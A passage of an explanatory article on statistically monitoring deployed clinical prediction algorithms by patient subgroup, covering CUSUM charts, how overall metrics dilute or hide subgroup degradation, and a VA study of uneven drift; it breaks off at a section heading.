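# Monitoring medical algorithms by patient subgroup: groups named in advance, groups named wrongly, and the cost of searching

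## What does it mean to monitor a deployed algorithm, and when does an alarm sound?

Hospitals use prediction algorithms to estimate, from a patient's record, the chance of a future event such as an infection, a dangerous fall in blood pressure, or a return to hospital soon after discharge. Developers test an algorithm before anyone relies on it, and a hospital accepts it based on those tests. Afterwards, patients, treatments and record-keeping habits keep changing, and the predictions may get worse. Post-deployment monitoring means checking, for as long as the algorithm is in use, that it performs about as well as it did at acceptance. A fall from that level is called degradation.

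The simplest monitor tracks one figure for all patients. Subgroup monitoring tracks separate figures for groups such as patients over 80 or patients on dialysis, because a fall confined to one group can leave the overall figure almost unchanged. Both use the same statistical methods.

### Prediction, outcome and standard

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) considers an algorithm that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. The clinician sees the predicted risk and either books a follow-up appointment for five days later or sends the patient home without one. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), which proposes a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, describes the effects of a wrong score. If the score is too low, a patient who needed support goes home without it, and an infection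 or medication problem can continue unnoticed. If it is too high, a patient who would have been fine takes up home-nursing time that someone else needed.

To judge the algorithm, the hospital needs its prediction for each patient, what happened to that patient in the next 30 days, and a standard to hold the results against. Suppose that at acceptance it had followed 1,000 discharged patients, with these (invented) results:

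| | Returned within 30 days | Did not return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 64 | 736 | 800 |

The error rate is the share of all predictions that were wrong, here 140 plus 64 out of 1,000, or 20.4%. It is a poor guide on its own, because a useless algorithm that never flagged anybody would have been wrong only 124 times. Two other figures separate the two kinds of mistake. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who did return, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who stayed out of hospital, here 736 of 800, or 92%.

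Unlike all of these measures, calibration does not depend on where the hospital draws the line between high and low risk. An algorithm is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 come back, and likewise at every other level of risk.

### Why the figures move

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, separate changes in who the patients are from changes in what a given record implies. The first they call covariate shift and the second concept drift. (They also list label shift, where the outcome itself becomes more or less common, as flu does in winter.)

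The difference matters because PPV and NPV respond to both. If half of the flagged patients have a true risk of 20% and half a true risk of 40%, the PPV is 30%. When a new surgical ward opens and sends in more patients of the 20% kind, until they make up three quarters of those flagged, PPV drops to 25%, though every predicted risk is as accurate as before. If the hospital instead closes its home-nursing programme, patients with the same records come back more often, and a predicted 20% now means 30% in reality. The algorithm is then wrong, and someone has to recalibrate or retrain it. A chart of the gap between predicted risk and actual outcome can separate these cases, which a chart of PPV alone cannot, at least if the algorithm was well calibrated to begin with, because a change in the mix of patients then leaves the average gap at zero.

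An algorithm's measured performance can also change by chance. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) use a distinction from hospital quality control between common-cause variation, the ordinary scatter in any process, and special-cause variation, an unexpected change in the system. A monitor should raise an alarm only for special-cause variation.

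### Monitoring as a test that never finishes

Statisticians treat monitoring as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which is kept unless there is enough evidence against it, is that performance has fallen by no more than a set tolerance. Dolin and colleagues write it as $M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} \le \tau$, where $M_{t_0}$ is performance before deployment, $M_{t_1}$ is performance after it, and $\tau$ is the largest drop clinicians would accept. If the NPV was 92% at acceptance and the tolerance is two points, the null hypothesis is that the NPV is still at least 90%.

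An ordinary test looks at the data once. A monitor looks again with every new patient, and Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe it with two quantities. The chart statistic sums up the evidence of degradation so far. The control limit is the value it has to exceed, and the first time it does so, the alarm sounds. Four properties then tell a hospital what it is getting:

- Type I error is the probability of an alarm within a stated period when nothing has degraded. In their simulations they set the limits so that it was 10% over 4,000 patients.
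- Power is the probability of an alarm when something has degraded.
- Detection delay is the time, or the number of patients, between the start of degradation and the alarm.
- The average time to a false alarm is an alternative to Type I error, and often easier to picture: a chart might give a false alarm about once a year.

The definition of Type I error has to include a time period because the chance of a false alarm grows with repeated testing. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run separately on each month's patients, has a 46% chance of at least one within a year. The control limit has to allow for all these tests, and for even more when a hospital monitors several groups.

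### The CUSUM chart, worked by hand

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, came out of industrial process control in the 1950s. For a quantity $x$ that should stay low, such as an error, the recursion is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - K), \qquad S_0 = 0.$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the average of $x$ when all is well. The chart subtracts the reference value $K$ each time so that ordinary scatter does not build up. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ exceeds the control limit $H$.

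For each patient the algorithm did not flag, $x$ is 1 if the patient returned and 0 if not. At acceptance 8% returned, so $\mu_0 = 0.08$. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give the standard rule for $K$, which is half the change one wants to detect. A hospital that wants to detect a rise from 8% to 12% therefore sets $K = 0.02$. Each patient who does not return moves the sum down by 0.10, and each who returns moves it up by 0.90. For illustration, $H$ is 2.

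| Patient | Outcome | Change | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stayed home | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | stayed home | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | returned | +0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | stayed home | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | stayed home | −0.10 | 0.70 |
| 6 | stayed home | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 7 | returned | +0.90 | 1.50 |
| 8 | stayed home | −0.10 | 1.40 |
| 9 | stayed home | −0.10 | 1.30 |
| 10 | returned | +0.90 | 2.20 (alarm) |

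The first two patients leave the sum at zero because it cannot go negative. Without that floor, a long good spell would push the sum far below zero, and a later bad spell would take longer to detect. A limit of 2 would be too low for a hospital to use, because three returns among eight patients, as in patients 3 to 10, happen by luck about 2% of the time even when the true rate is 8%.

Suppose the hospital discharges 100 unflagged patients a month, and their readmission rate rises from 8% to 12% and stays there. The usual monthly chart sounds an alarm when a month is more than three standard deviations above normal, which here means 17 or more readmissions. A typical month after the change has 12, which looks like mild bad luck. Only about one month in eleven reaches 17, and the chart judges each month separately, so the average wait for an alarm is most of a year. The CUSUM carries its sum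 forward from month to month, and after the change the sum rises by an average of 0.02 per patient, or 2 a month. With a realistic limit of 12, it detects the rise after about 500 patients, or five months, and produces a false alarm roughly every thirty years, about as rarely as the monthly chart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* likewise favors CUSUM over methods that compare windows of data, because those methods tend to miss small, gradual shifts.

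With any such chart, detecting a change sooner means more false alarms. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, half of them scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used simulations to measure this trade-off in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*. They had a daily performance score fall from 0.86 to 0.83, with a day-to-day standard deviation (SD) of 0.05, and ran each setting 1,000 times.

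| Limit $H$ (in SDs) | Reference value $K$ (in SDs) | Average detection delay (days) | Average time between false alarms (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 26.5 | 404 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 37.2 | 1,251 |
| 4 | 1 | 184 | 8,197 |
| 5 | 1 | 424 | 62,519 |

The results in the lower half of the table are very poor because $K$ was too high. The drop was 0.6 standard deviations, so the matching $K$ would have been 0.3. With $K$ at 1, the chart subtracts more each day than the degradation adds, so the sum tends to fall even after the change, and an alarm comes only when several bad days happen to cluster. A hospital has to decide beforehand how small a change it wants to detect. Free software described in FDA's *AIM-CU documentation* then takes an acceptable false-alarm rate, returns the settings, and estimates the delay for a change of a given size.

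*Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* uses two models, one for a process that is performing as expected and one for a process that is not. An alarm means that the second model now fits the incoming data better. Finding the cause takes a separate investigation. The first model has to be right, so the chart needs an initial period of good performance from which to estimate the normal average and scatter. In synthetic data, Roy and colleagues found that false alarms and missed changes depended much more on which simulated cohort they had drawn than on the disease, and a limit tuned on one cohort did not carry over to the next.

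### Outcomes come late, and some never come

If a patient goes home on 1 March, the hospital cannot count an unflagged discharge as correct until 31 March, so the five months in the example become six. Other outcomes, such as death within a year or a second cancer, take longer. Dolin and colleagues point out that labels, the true outcomes used to check predictions, are often costly or missing. A chart's delay is measured in labelled patients, so a hospital with half as many per month waits twice as long for the same alarm. The wait also doubles if the chart can use only half of the patients.

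Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggested using an earlier outcome as a stand-in, such as checking how well an algorithm that predicts survival to 30 days predicts survival to five days. For readmission, the equivalent would be returns within a week. Charts built on the time until an event, like the one in *Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs*, count each patient's days of follow-up as they accrue, so a patient ten days out of hospital already contributes data. Another option is to chart the algorithm's output, which requires no outcomes. The feasibility study *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used CUSUM charts adjusted for age and sex to track how often commercial chest X-ray software reported each finding. This is quick and cheap, but it would miss the closure of the nursing programme, because the patients' outcomes would change while their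 records and predicted risks stayed the same.

The worst problem is that a useful algorithm changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 60 of the 200 flagged patients would return without follow-up care, and that care prevents a third of those returns. Then only 40 return, and PPV appears to fall from 30% to 20% although the algorithm picks out the same patients as before. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* notes that this bias grows with the success of the tool. NPV can err in the other direction. If it is computed among patients who got no follow-up, it comes out too high, because these are mostly the patients whom everyone expected to do well. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that a chart of such figures can give too many alarms or too few.

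The proposed remedy is to weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of receiving the care they received, so that the few high-risk patients sent home without a follow-up appointment stand in for the many who were given one. This works only if such patients exist, and there are fewer of them the more closely clinicians follow the algorithm. Assigning follow-up at random, or withholding the score from a random sample of patients, would produce more of them, but both raise an ethical problem once people believe the tool helps.

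### A year of charts in Amsterdam

Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, avoided this feedback by hiding the predictions from physicians. Their algorithm estimates the chance that a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive, so that emergency doctors can skip cultures that are almost sure to be negative. It ran in the background of the record system at Amsterdam UMC from October 2021 to September 2022, over 3,035 visits.

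Each month the team computed, among other figures, the AUC (the probability that a patient with a positive culture scores higher than one with a negative culture) and the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome). Instead of using CUSUM, they plotted each monthly value, and the difference between successive months, against limits derived from the data's own average and scatter. AUC averaged 0.78 and the Brier score 0.10, and both stayed within their limits. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell as the pandemic eased and went outside its limits, signalling a change in patient mix.

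The authors concluded that the model was robust, but the charts were not very sensitive. With about 250 visits a month and a positivity rate of 13.4%, there were only about 34 positive cultures a month, and the charts treated monthly AUCs from 0.68 to 0.86 as ordinary variation. They could therefore have missed a moderate fall in AUC. The Brier score is also less reassuring than it looks, since predicting 13.4% for every visit would have scored about 0.116.

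A randomised trial of the tool began in February 2024. *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning* (van der Zaag, Bhagirath and colleagues, 2024) describes plans to enrol 7,584 patients, with the last follow-up expected in February 2027, and to check performance every three months, both overall and in groups defined by other illnesses. In the intervention arm, staff cancel the culture when the predicted chance is below 5%. Because a cancelled culture gives no result, only the control arm can show whether the tool is right about patients it rates below 5%.

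### Since 2022

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) urged hospitals to set up units to look after algorithms as quality departments look after procedures. They supported this with a simulation in which a CUSUM chart for a hypothetical blood-pressure alarm detected a sudden change five patients after it began. In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) applied CUSUM to software that reads mammograms and detected a change of 1.5 standard deviations within five days on average, with about 293 days between false alarms. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM to monitor AI "judges" that grade the output of other clinical AI, such as software that drafts visit notes. The chart would track how often clinicians disagree with the judge on audited cases.

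Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched the literature up to November 2023 and found 39 sources that gave a metric or statistical method. A third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, another third were simulations, and nine reported a method tested or used in a clinic. Three of the 39 proposed tracking performance separately by patient subgroup, and one of those had done so in practice.

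## Why can overall performance look steady while one group of patients is harmed?

An overall error rate is an average across all patients, so a small group has little effect on it. If an algorithm starts to fail for that group, the overall rate rises much less than the group's own rate.

### Dilution

Let $a$ be the group's prevalence, meaning its share of all monitored patients. Let $M_G$ be the algorithm's performance in the group and $M_R$ its performance among the rest. Overall performance is then

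$$M = a\,M_G + (1-a)\,M_R.$$

If performance in the group falls by $d$ and nothing changes for the rest, $M$ falls by only $a \times d$, an effect called dilution.

Suppose an algorithm is wrong for 15% of patients in every group when it is accepted for use. Then the laboratory that serves the dialysis unit changes how it reports a blood test, and the error rate among dialysis patients, who make up 10% of the total, rises to 25%. The overall error rate rises to 16% (0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 15%). The algorithm now makes ten more wrong predictions per 1,000 patients, all of them among the 100 dialysis patients.

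To see how long a hospital would take to notice, consider the simplest monitor, a single one-sided test against a known starting rate. The number of outcomes it needs is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to detect and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one patient's result, which for an error rate of 15% is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The two $z$ values come from the normal curve and are 1.645 for a Type I error of 5% and 0.842 for a power of 80%. The top of the fraction is 0.788. Dividing it by 0.01² gives the number of patients needed for overall monitoring, and dividing it by 0.10² gives the number needed to monitor the dialysis patients alone.

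| | Change to detect | Outcomes needed | Patients the hospital must see | Time at 100 outcomes a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall monitoring | 1 point | about 7,900 | about 7,900 | 79 weeks |
| Monitoring exactly the affected group | 10 points | about 79 group members | about 790 | 8 weeks |

The tenfold difference comes from the group's share of patients, $a$. Overall monitoring needs a number of patients proportional to $1/(ad)^2$. Monitoring the group needs a number of members proportional to $1/d^2$, and the hospital must see a number of patients proportional to $1/(ad^2)$ to reach that many members. Overall monitoring therefore takes $1/a$ times as long, or 50 times as long for a group that makes up 2% of patients.

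If the hospital waits 79 weeks, it treats 790 dialysis patients and makes 79 more wrong predictions about them than it would have made before the change, compared with about eight more if it waits eight weeks. An overall test at week eight would have had only a 20% chance of raising an alarm, against 5% if nothing had gone wrong.

The calculation rests on several assumptions. The normal approximation is tolerable for 79 patients with about 12 expected errors, but it would fail if errors were much rarer. The assumption of constant variance is slightly wrong, because error counts vary more at a 25% error rate than at 15%. Allowing for that, monitoring the group needs about 91 members (910 patients) and overall monitoring needs about 8,030 patients, so the ratio is nearer nine than ten. The calculation also assumes that performance drops equally throughout the group. If only half the dialysis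 patients were affected, that half would be the better group to monitor. It also assumes no change outside the group. If the error rate among everyone else also rose by one point, the overall change would be 1.9 points, and overall monitoring would need only about 2,200 patients. A chart that tests after every patient needs more data than a single test, whether it covers the group or everyone.

A tolerance, such as the $\tau$ in the null hypothesis of Dolin and colleagues, can prevent overall monitoring from ever detecting the harm. If the tolerance is two points, a rise from 15% to 16% is acceptable by definition, and monitoring more patients would not produce a genuine alarm. Only a group larger than $\tau/d$, here a fifth of all patients, could push the average past the tolerance. With the same tolerance, a monitor of the dialysis group alone would still have eight points to detect, which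 would take about 123 members of the group, or 12 weeks.

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to work out how large a drop in one group a small overall change could hide. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) imagine a readmission algorithm that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% in another. If a tenth of the patients accounted for the whole difference, accuracy among them would be 20 points lower at the second hospital. Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024) give an example from outside medicine in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, using a model that predicts income from census records. When pay rises for women under 36 in private-sector jobs, who make up about 10% of the people in the data, the model's accuracy for them drops sharply but its overall accuracy barely changes.

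A group's weight in overall PPV is its share of flagged patients, and its weight in overall NPV is its share of unflagged patients. Either can differ a good deal from its share of all patients. If an algorithm flags 200 of 1,000 patients, including 60 from a group of 100 very ill patients, that group makes up 30% of the flagged patients and 5% of the unflagged ones. A ten-point fall in the group's PPV then lowers overall PPV by three points, but a ten-point fall in its NPV lowers overall NPV by only half a point. NPV covers the patients who go home without follow-up, so the overall figure here is less sensitive to the mistakes that leave very ill patients without care.

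### Changes that cancel

Dilution slows detection, and offsetting improvements among other patients can prevent it altogether. In the running example, the overall error rate stays at 15% if the rate among the other 90% of patients improves from 15% to 13.9%. Tidier record-keeping on the general wards could produce an improvement that small. An overall monitor then has no change in the overall rate to detect, whether it covers 8,000 patients or 8 million.

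Overall calibration can hide errors in one group in the same way. Suppose the algorithm assigns a 20% risk to a set of patients, a tenth of whom are on dialysis. If 29 in 100 of the dialysis patients return to hospital and 19 in 100 of the others do, 20 in 100 return overall. The algorithm is perfectly calibrated at that level of risk by the usual definition, but it underestimates the dialysis patients' risk by nearly a third.

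A change in the mix of patients can also hide harm to one group. If more patients arrive from a group for which the algorithm has always done well, average performance rises even though predictions have not improved for any group, and that rise can offset a decline in another group.

*Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) includes an example in which SCORE2, a European cardiovascular risk score, guides who gets cholesterol-lowering treatment. Net benefit counts the patients whom a policy rightly treats and subtracts a penalty for those it treats needlessly. At a treatment threshold of 3% risk, the net benefit of using the score was 0.0009 higher than that of treating everybody, equivalent to roughly one extra correctly treated patient per 1,000. But using the score was better than treating everybody for one sex and worse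 for the other. The 3% threshold was chosen because it gave opposite results for men and women, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. A well-calibrated model should never do worse than treating everybody, which suggests that SCORE2 was poorly calibrated for one sex at that threshold. The example covers a single moment, but opposite changes over time would cancel in an overall chart in the same way.

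### Measures that are not averages of their group values

The overall figure for each measure so far can be calculated from the groups' figures and weights. Statisticians call such measures collapsible. The AUC is not collapsible because it is an average over pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without, and in many of those pairs the two patients belong to different groups.

With two groups, $G$ for the affected patients and $R$ for the rest, the decomposition set out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) is

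$$\text{AUC} = w_{GG}\,\text{AUC}_G + w_{RR}\,\text{AUC}_R + w_{GR}\,\text{xAUC}_{GR} + w_{RG}\,\text{xAUC}_{RG}.$$

The cross-group term $\text{xAUC}_{GR}$ is the probability that a patient in $G$ who has the outcome scores higher than a patient in $R$ who does not. Its weight is the share of patients with the outcome who are in $G$, multiplied by the share of patients without it who are in $R$. If the outcome is equally common in both groups and $G$ holds 10% of patients, pairs within $G$ make up 1% of the total, pairs within $R$ 81%, and mixed pairs 18%.

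Comparisons between patients from different groups can make the overall AUC very different from the AUC within each group. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an extreme example. Patients in one group score 5 if they have the outcome and 4 if they do not, and patients in the other score 9 and 8. The ranking within each group is perfect, so both group AUCs are 1. But a patient with the outcome in the first group always ranks below a patient without it in the second. If the groups are the same size and half of each has the outcome, a quarter of all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without are ranked in the wrong order, and the overall AUC is 0.75. If the groups are split 90 to 10, it is 0.91. A hospital whose patient mix moved from one split to the other would therefore see its AUC change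 by 0.16 even though the algorithm scored patients in the same way as before.

This can also mislead a hospital that is choosing a replacement for its algorithm. An alternative with an AUC of 0.8 in each group and 0.8 overall would have a higher overall AUC than the perfect ranker but a lower one in both groups. Movahhedrad and colleagues looked for such reversals in 595 pairs of scores meant to detect a language model's wrong answers. In 66 pairs, one score did better on all four sets of questions but worse on some mixture of them. They do not claim that such a mixture would occur in practice.

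A steady overall AUC is the more worrying case for monitoring. Suppose the scores of patients with and without the outcome follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.78, the average in the Amsterdam blood-culture charts. If the scores of 10% of patients became pure noise, centred between the curves, the overall AUC would fall only to about 0.754, well within the Amsterdam limits.

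Charting the group's own AUC would reveal that failure, but not a uniform drop in the group's scores. Suppose a missing diagnosis code lowers the score of everyone in the group by half a standard deviation. Their ranking within the group does not change, so the group's AUC stays at 0.78, and the overall AUC slips only to 0.778. If the hospital's threshold used to catch 70% of the group's patients who went on to have the outcome, it now catches 51%. A chart of missed cases, or of predicted against actual risk, would show the problem.

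In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared how well PREVENT, an equation for cardiovascular risk, performed across patient groups, using the records of 166,088 patients. They argue that an AUC calculated only within a group is a poor guide when doctors apply one treatment threshold to everybody. They instead count every pair of patients with at least one member in the group. They first used the concordance index, a measure related to the AUC, which measures how often the patient with the earlier event had the higher score. Within groups, the index was 0.683 for patients with public insurance and 0.787 for those with private insurance. When they included mixed pairs, the values were 0.630 and 0.816, so the gap grew from 0.104 to 0.186.

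Other results from the same study make it hard to say which group is worse off. On the concordance index with mixed pairs, Hispanic patients did better than non-Hispanic patients, at 0.841 against 0.775. On the AUC with mixed pairs, which treats the same events as a yes-or-no outcome, they did worse, at 0.710 against 0.785. The within-group figures differed by 0.01 or less in both analyses. Mixed pairs clearly matter, but the figures based on them also depend on how common the outcome is in each group and how long each group is followed, so either of those, as well as the algorithm, could change the figures.

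### Old gaps and new falls

An algorithm may have served a group badly from the first day. That is a standing gap, not degradation. The two call for different responses, because a standing gap should have come up when the hospital decided whether to accept the algorithm, while degradation means that something has changed since. With error rates like those of the running example, the possibilities look like this:

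| | Group's error rate, at acceptance and now | Everyone else's error rate | Gap now | Has the group degraded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing gap | 25%, 25% | 15%, 15% | 10 points | No |
| New degradation | 15%, 25% | 15%, 15% | 10 points | Yes |
| Degradation for all | 15%, 25% | 15%, 25% | none | Yes |
| The others get worse | 25%, 25% | 15%, 25% | none | No |

A monitor that only compares the group with everyone else cannot distinguish a long-standing gap from new degradation, and it misses degradation that affects everyone equally. In the last row, it would even show fairness improving, although no patient is better off. Comparing each group with its own past performance avoids these mistakes, provided the hospital measured it. If the hospital assumes that dialysis patients started at the overall 15% when they really started at 25%, the chart will soon raise an alarm about a problem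 that has existed since the algorithm was introduced.

A group's starting level is hard to measure when the group is small. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examines predictions of death in MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records from Boston. Sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model predicted, was 0.805 for Black patients. It was 0.944 for Black women with Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and 0.400 for Black women in the "other" insurance category. The 0.400 is weak evidence of a serious gap hidden by the 0.805, because there were only five deaths among the 106 patients in that group, of which the model predicted two. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. Half of the groups in the study that combined ethnicity, sex and insurance had five deaths or fewer.

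### Uneven drift in surgical patients

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) defines fairness drift as performance drifting differently in different groups over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 11 years of records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), covering 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, using predictors from a risk calculator that American surgeons already use. They then measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023 for Black and White patients and for women and men. They corrected a second version of each model whenever a drift detector found that its overall calibration had worsened.

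At the outset, accuracy was 9 to 12.5 points higher for women than for men, yet the models caught a smaller share of women's readmissions (14 points lower) and pneumonias (18 points lower). This can happen because complications were rarer among women and the same threshold applied to everyone. Only about 1% of patients died, so the accuracy of the mortality model depended almost entirely on the 99% who survived.

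Over the following decade the original models drifted in several ways:

- The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients. Accuracy fell faster for Black patients, and the gap widened.
- For all three outcomes the difference in accuracy between women and men grew.
- The pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women and worsened for men, so the calibration gap narrowed. This is the last row of the table above, in real data.
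- The readmission model got worse overall, while its gaps between Black and White patients stayed about the same.

Corrections aimed at the whole population did not reliably help the subgroups. After six corrections to the readmission model, the accuracy gap between women and men returned to about its original size. Four corrections to the pneumonia model did not change the accuracy gap between women and men or close the gap that had opened between Black and White patients. Because 91% of the operations were on men, the corrections improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, and the calibration gap between them, which had narrowed, widened again.

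This is good evidence that drift is uneven. It is weaker evidence that a steady average hides uneven drift, because overall accuracy and calibration fell in all three original models. Women had 9.3% of the operations after 2013, close to the 10% in the running example, so a ten-point fall in accuracy for women alone would have lowered overall accuracy by less than a point. Their share of operations also rose from 7.6% to 11.5% over the study. The mortality model was 12.5 points more accurate for women, so this rise alone would have increased its overall accuracy by about half a point, enough to hide a real fall of the same size.

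Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory. They did not correct for testing many trends, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01. Nine measures, three outcomes and two comparisons give 54 possible gap trends in the original models. At that threshold, chance alone would produce about one trend in every two such studies. They report at least ten, so chance is unlikely to explain all of them. Some of the ten overlap, however, because accuracy and specificity are nearly the same number when the outcome is rare.

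Where they found no difference, the data were often too limited to detect one. They saw no initial gap in AUC between women and men, but the confidence interval for the mortality model ran from 22 points worse for women to 12 points better. Roy and colleagues point out that an audit can come back clean because there is no disparity, because the auditors looked at the wrong features, or because the group was too small.

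Even the VA's national records contain only about 3,700 operations on women per quarter after 2013, and at most about 36 deaths. With 36 deaths and a true sensitivity of 80%, chance alone can move measured sensitivity by up to 13 points either way, so a fall to 70% could go unnoticed for several quarters. A single hospital would have only a small fraction of those deaths.

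## How does a monitor with groups named in advance work?

A hospital that wants to detect a drop in an algorithm's performance among its dialysis patients must name that group in the monitoring plan beforehand and state the performance it expects for them. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues set out such a plan for the readmission algorithm. In their version, the algorithm gives two risks for each patient, one if the clinician books a follow-up appointment and one if not. A risk above a cut-off counts as a prediction that the patient will return, and a risk below it as a prediction that they will not.

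### Three criteria

In the formulas, $a$ is the treatment (1 for follow-up, 0 for none) and $v$ is the predicted class (1 for return, 0 for no return). $X$ is the patient's record and $\hat y(X,a)$ is the class the algorithm predicts under treatment $a$. $Y(a)$ is the outcome the patient would have under treatment $a$, whether or not they received it. A hospital can observe only one of a patient's two outcomes.

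The average criterion keeps overall PPV and NPV above set thresholds:

$$\Pr\big(Y(a)=v \mid \hat y(X,a)=v\big) \ge c_{av}.$$

The left side is a PPV when $v=1$ and an NPV when $v=0$. The hospital sets a threshold for each of these under each of the two treatments, four in all. One threshold might require that at least 28% of the patients the algorithm predicts would return without follow-up really would.

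The group criterion applies the same rule inside each named group $S_k$, with its own thresholds $c_{avk}$:

$$\Pr\big(Y(a)=v \mid \hat y(X,a)=v,\; X\in S_k\big) \ge c_{avk}.$$

The over-confidence criterion drops PPV and NPV and compares predicted risk $\hat f(x,a)$ with true risk:

$$\hat s(x,a)\,\big(\hat f(x,a) - \Pr(Y(a)=1\mid x)\big) \le \delta.$$

Here $\hat s$ is +1 if the predicted risk is above 50% and −1 if it is below, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. A predicted risk of 20% when the true risk is 29% violates the criterion by nine points minus $\delta$, as does a prediction of 80% when the true risk is 71%. A prediction of 30% when the true risk is 10% passes, because the error is towards 50%. Most discharged patients have a predicted risk well below 50%, so for readmission this criterion mainly catches underestimated risks and would miss many of the overestimates that waste home-nursing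 time.

The average criterion is the easiest to explain, since the hospital accepted the algorithm on its average figures. The over-confidence criterion is the strictest, because it has to hold for every kind of patient. An alarm under it may also mean the algorithm was poorly calibrated from the start.

### The group chart

For the group criterion, the chart statistic after patient $t$ is

$$\hat C(t) = \max_{k,v,a,\tau}\; w_{kv}\,\big(d_\tau + d_{\tau+1} + \dots + d_t\big), \qquad d_i = c_{avk} - \frac{R_i}{p_i}.$$

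$d_i$ is patient $i$'s contribution to the sum. It is 0 unless the patient belongs to group $k$ and the algorithm predicted class $v$ for them under treatment $a$. $R_i$ is 1 if the patient received treatment $a$ and had outcome $v$, and 0 otherwise, so wrong predictions raise the sum and correct ones lower it. $p_i$ is the probability that a patient with that record and that prediction would receive treatment $a$. For now, we can treat $p_i$ as 1. The weight $w_{kv}$ puts the groups on a common scale.

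Taking the largest sum over all start times $\tau$ has the same effect as the floor at zero in the ordinary CUSUM. In the ten-patient example, the chart reached 2.20 at patient 10, which is the total of the changes from patient 3 onwards and is larger than the total from any other start. Nobody knows when degradation began, so the chart uses the start time that gives the strongest evidence of it.

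The monitor also takes the maximum over groups, treatments and classes. Three groups, two treatments and two classes give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 running sums, which share one control limit. An alarm sounds when any sum crosses the limit, and the hospital can then look up which one it was, for example the sum for the NPV of dialysis patients without follow-up.

To set the limit, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulate many artificial histories in which the algorithm is only just within tolerance, and compute the full chart on each. They set it so that only the permitted 10% of these histories cross it. They checked the chart after every 50 of the 4,000 patients and spread the 10% evenly, so 0.125% of the histories could cross the limit for the first time at each of the 80 checks. Because every artificial history contains all the sums, the limit already accounts for the number of groups.

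### Thresholds and the data behind them

A group's threshold is its normal performance minus a tolerance, which was two points in the simulations. The hospital has to estimate normal performance from data, which takes a long time for a small group.

Suppose dialysis patients make up 10% of discharges, the algorithm leaves 80% of them unflagged, and their true NPV is 92%. An estimate from 100 unflagged dialysis patients has a standard error of 2.7 points, which is more than the tolerance. If the estimate happens to be 95%, the threshold becomes 93%, and the chart will count the group's usual performance as degradation. If it happens to be 89%, the chart will miss a fall of up to five points.

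Cutting the standard error to one point takes about 740 unflagged dialysis patients. The hospital has to follow 9,200 discharges to get that many, which takes 92 weeks at 100 a week. Estimating PPV that precisely takes more data, because fewer patients are flagged and the estimate is noisier. At a PPV of 30%, it takes 2,100 flagged dialysis patients, or 105,000 discharges. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that collecting such data may delay deployment.

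Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, found that a related chart gave more false alarms than its nominal 10% when there were few baseline patients, and that the rate fell to 10% as the baseline grew. Their chart reduces the problem by re-estimating normal performance after each patient and adjusting the control limit for the remaining uncertainty. The drawback is that patients seen after an unnoticed change also enter the baseline.

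### Weights that equalise the groups

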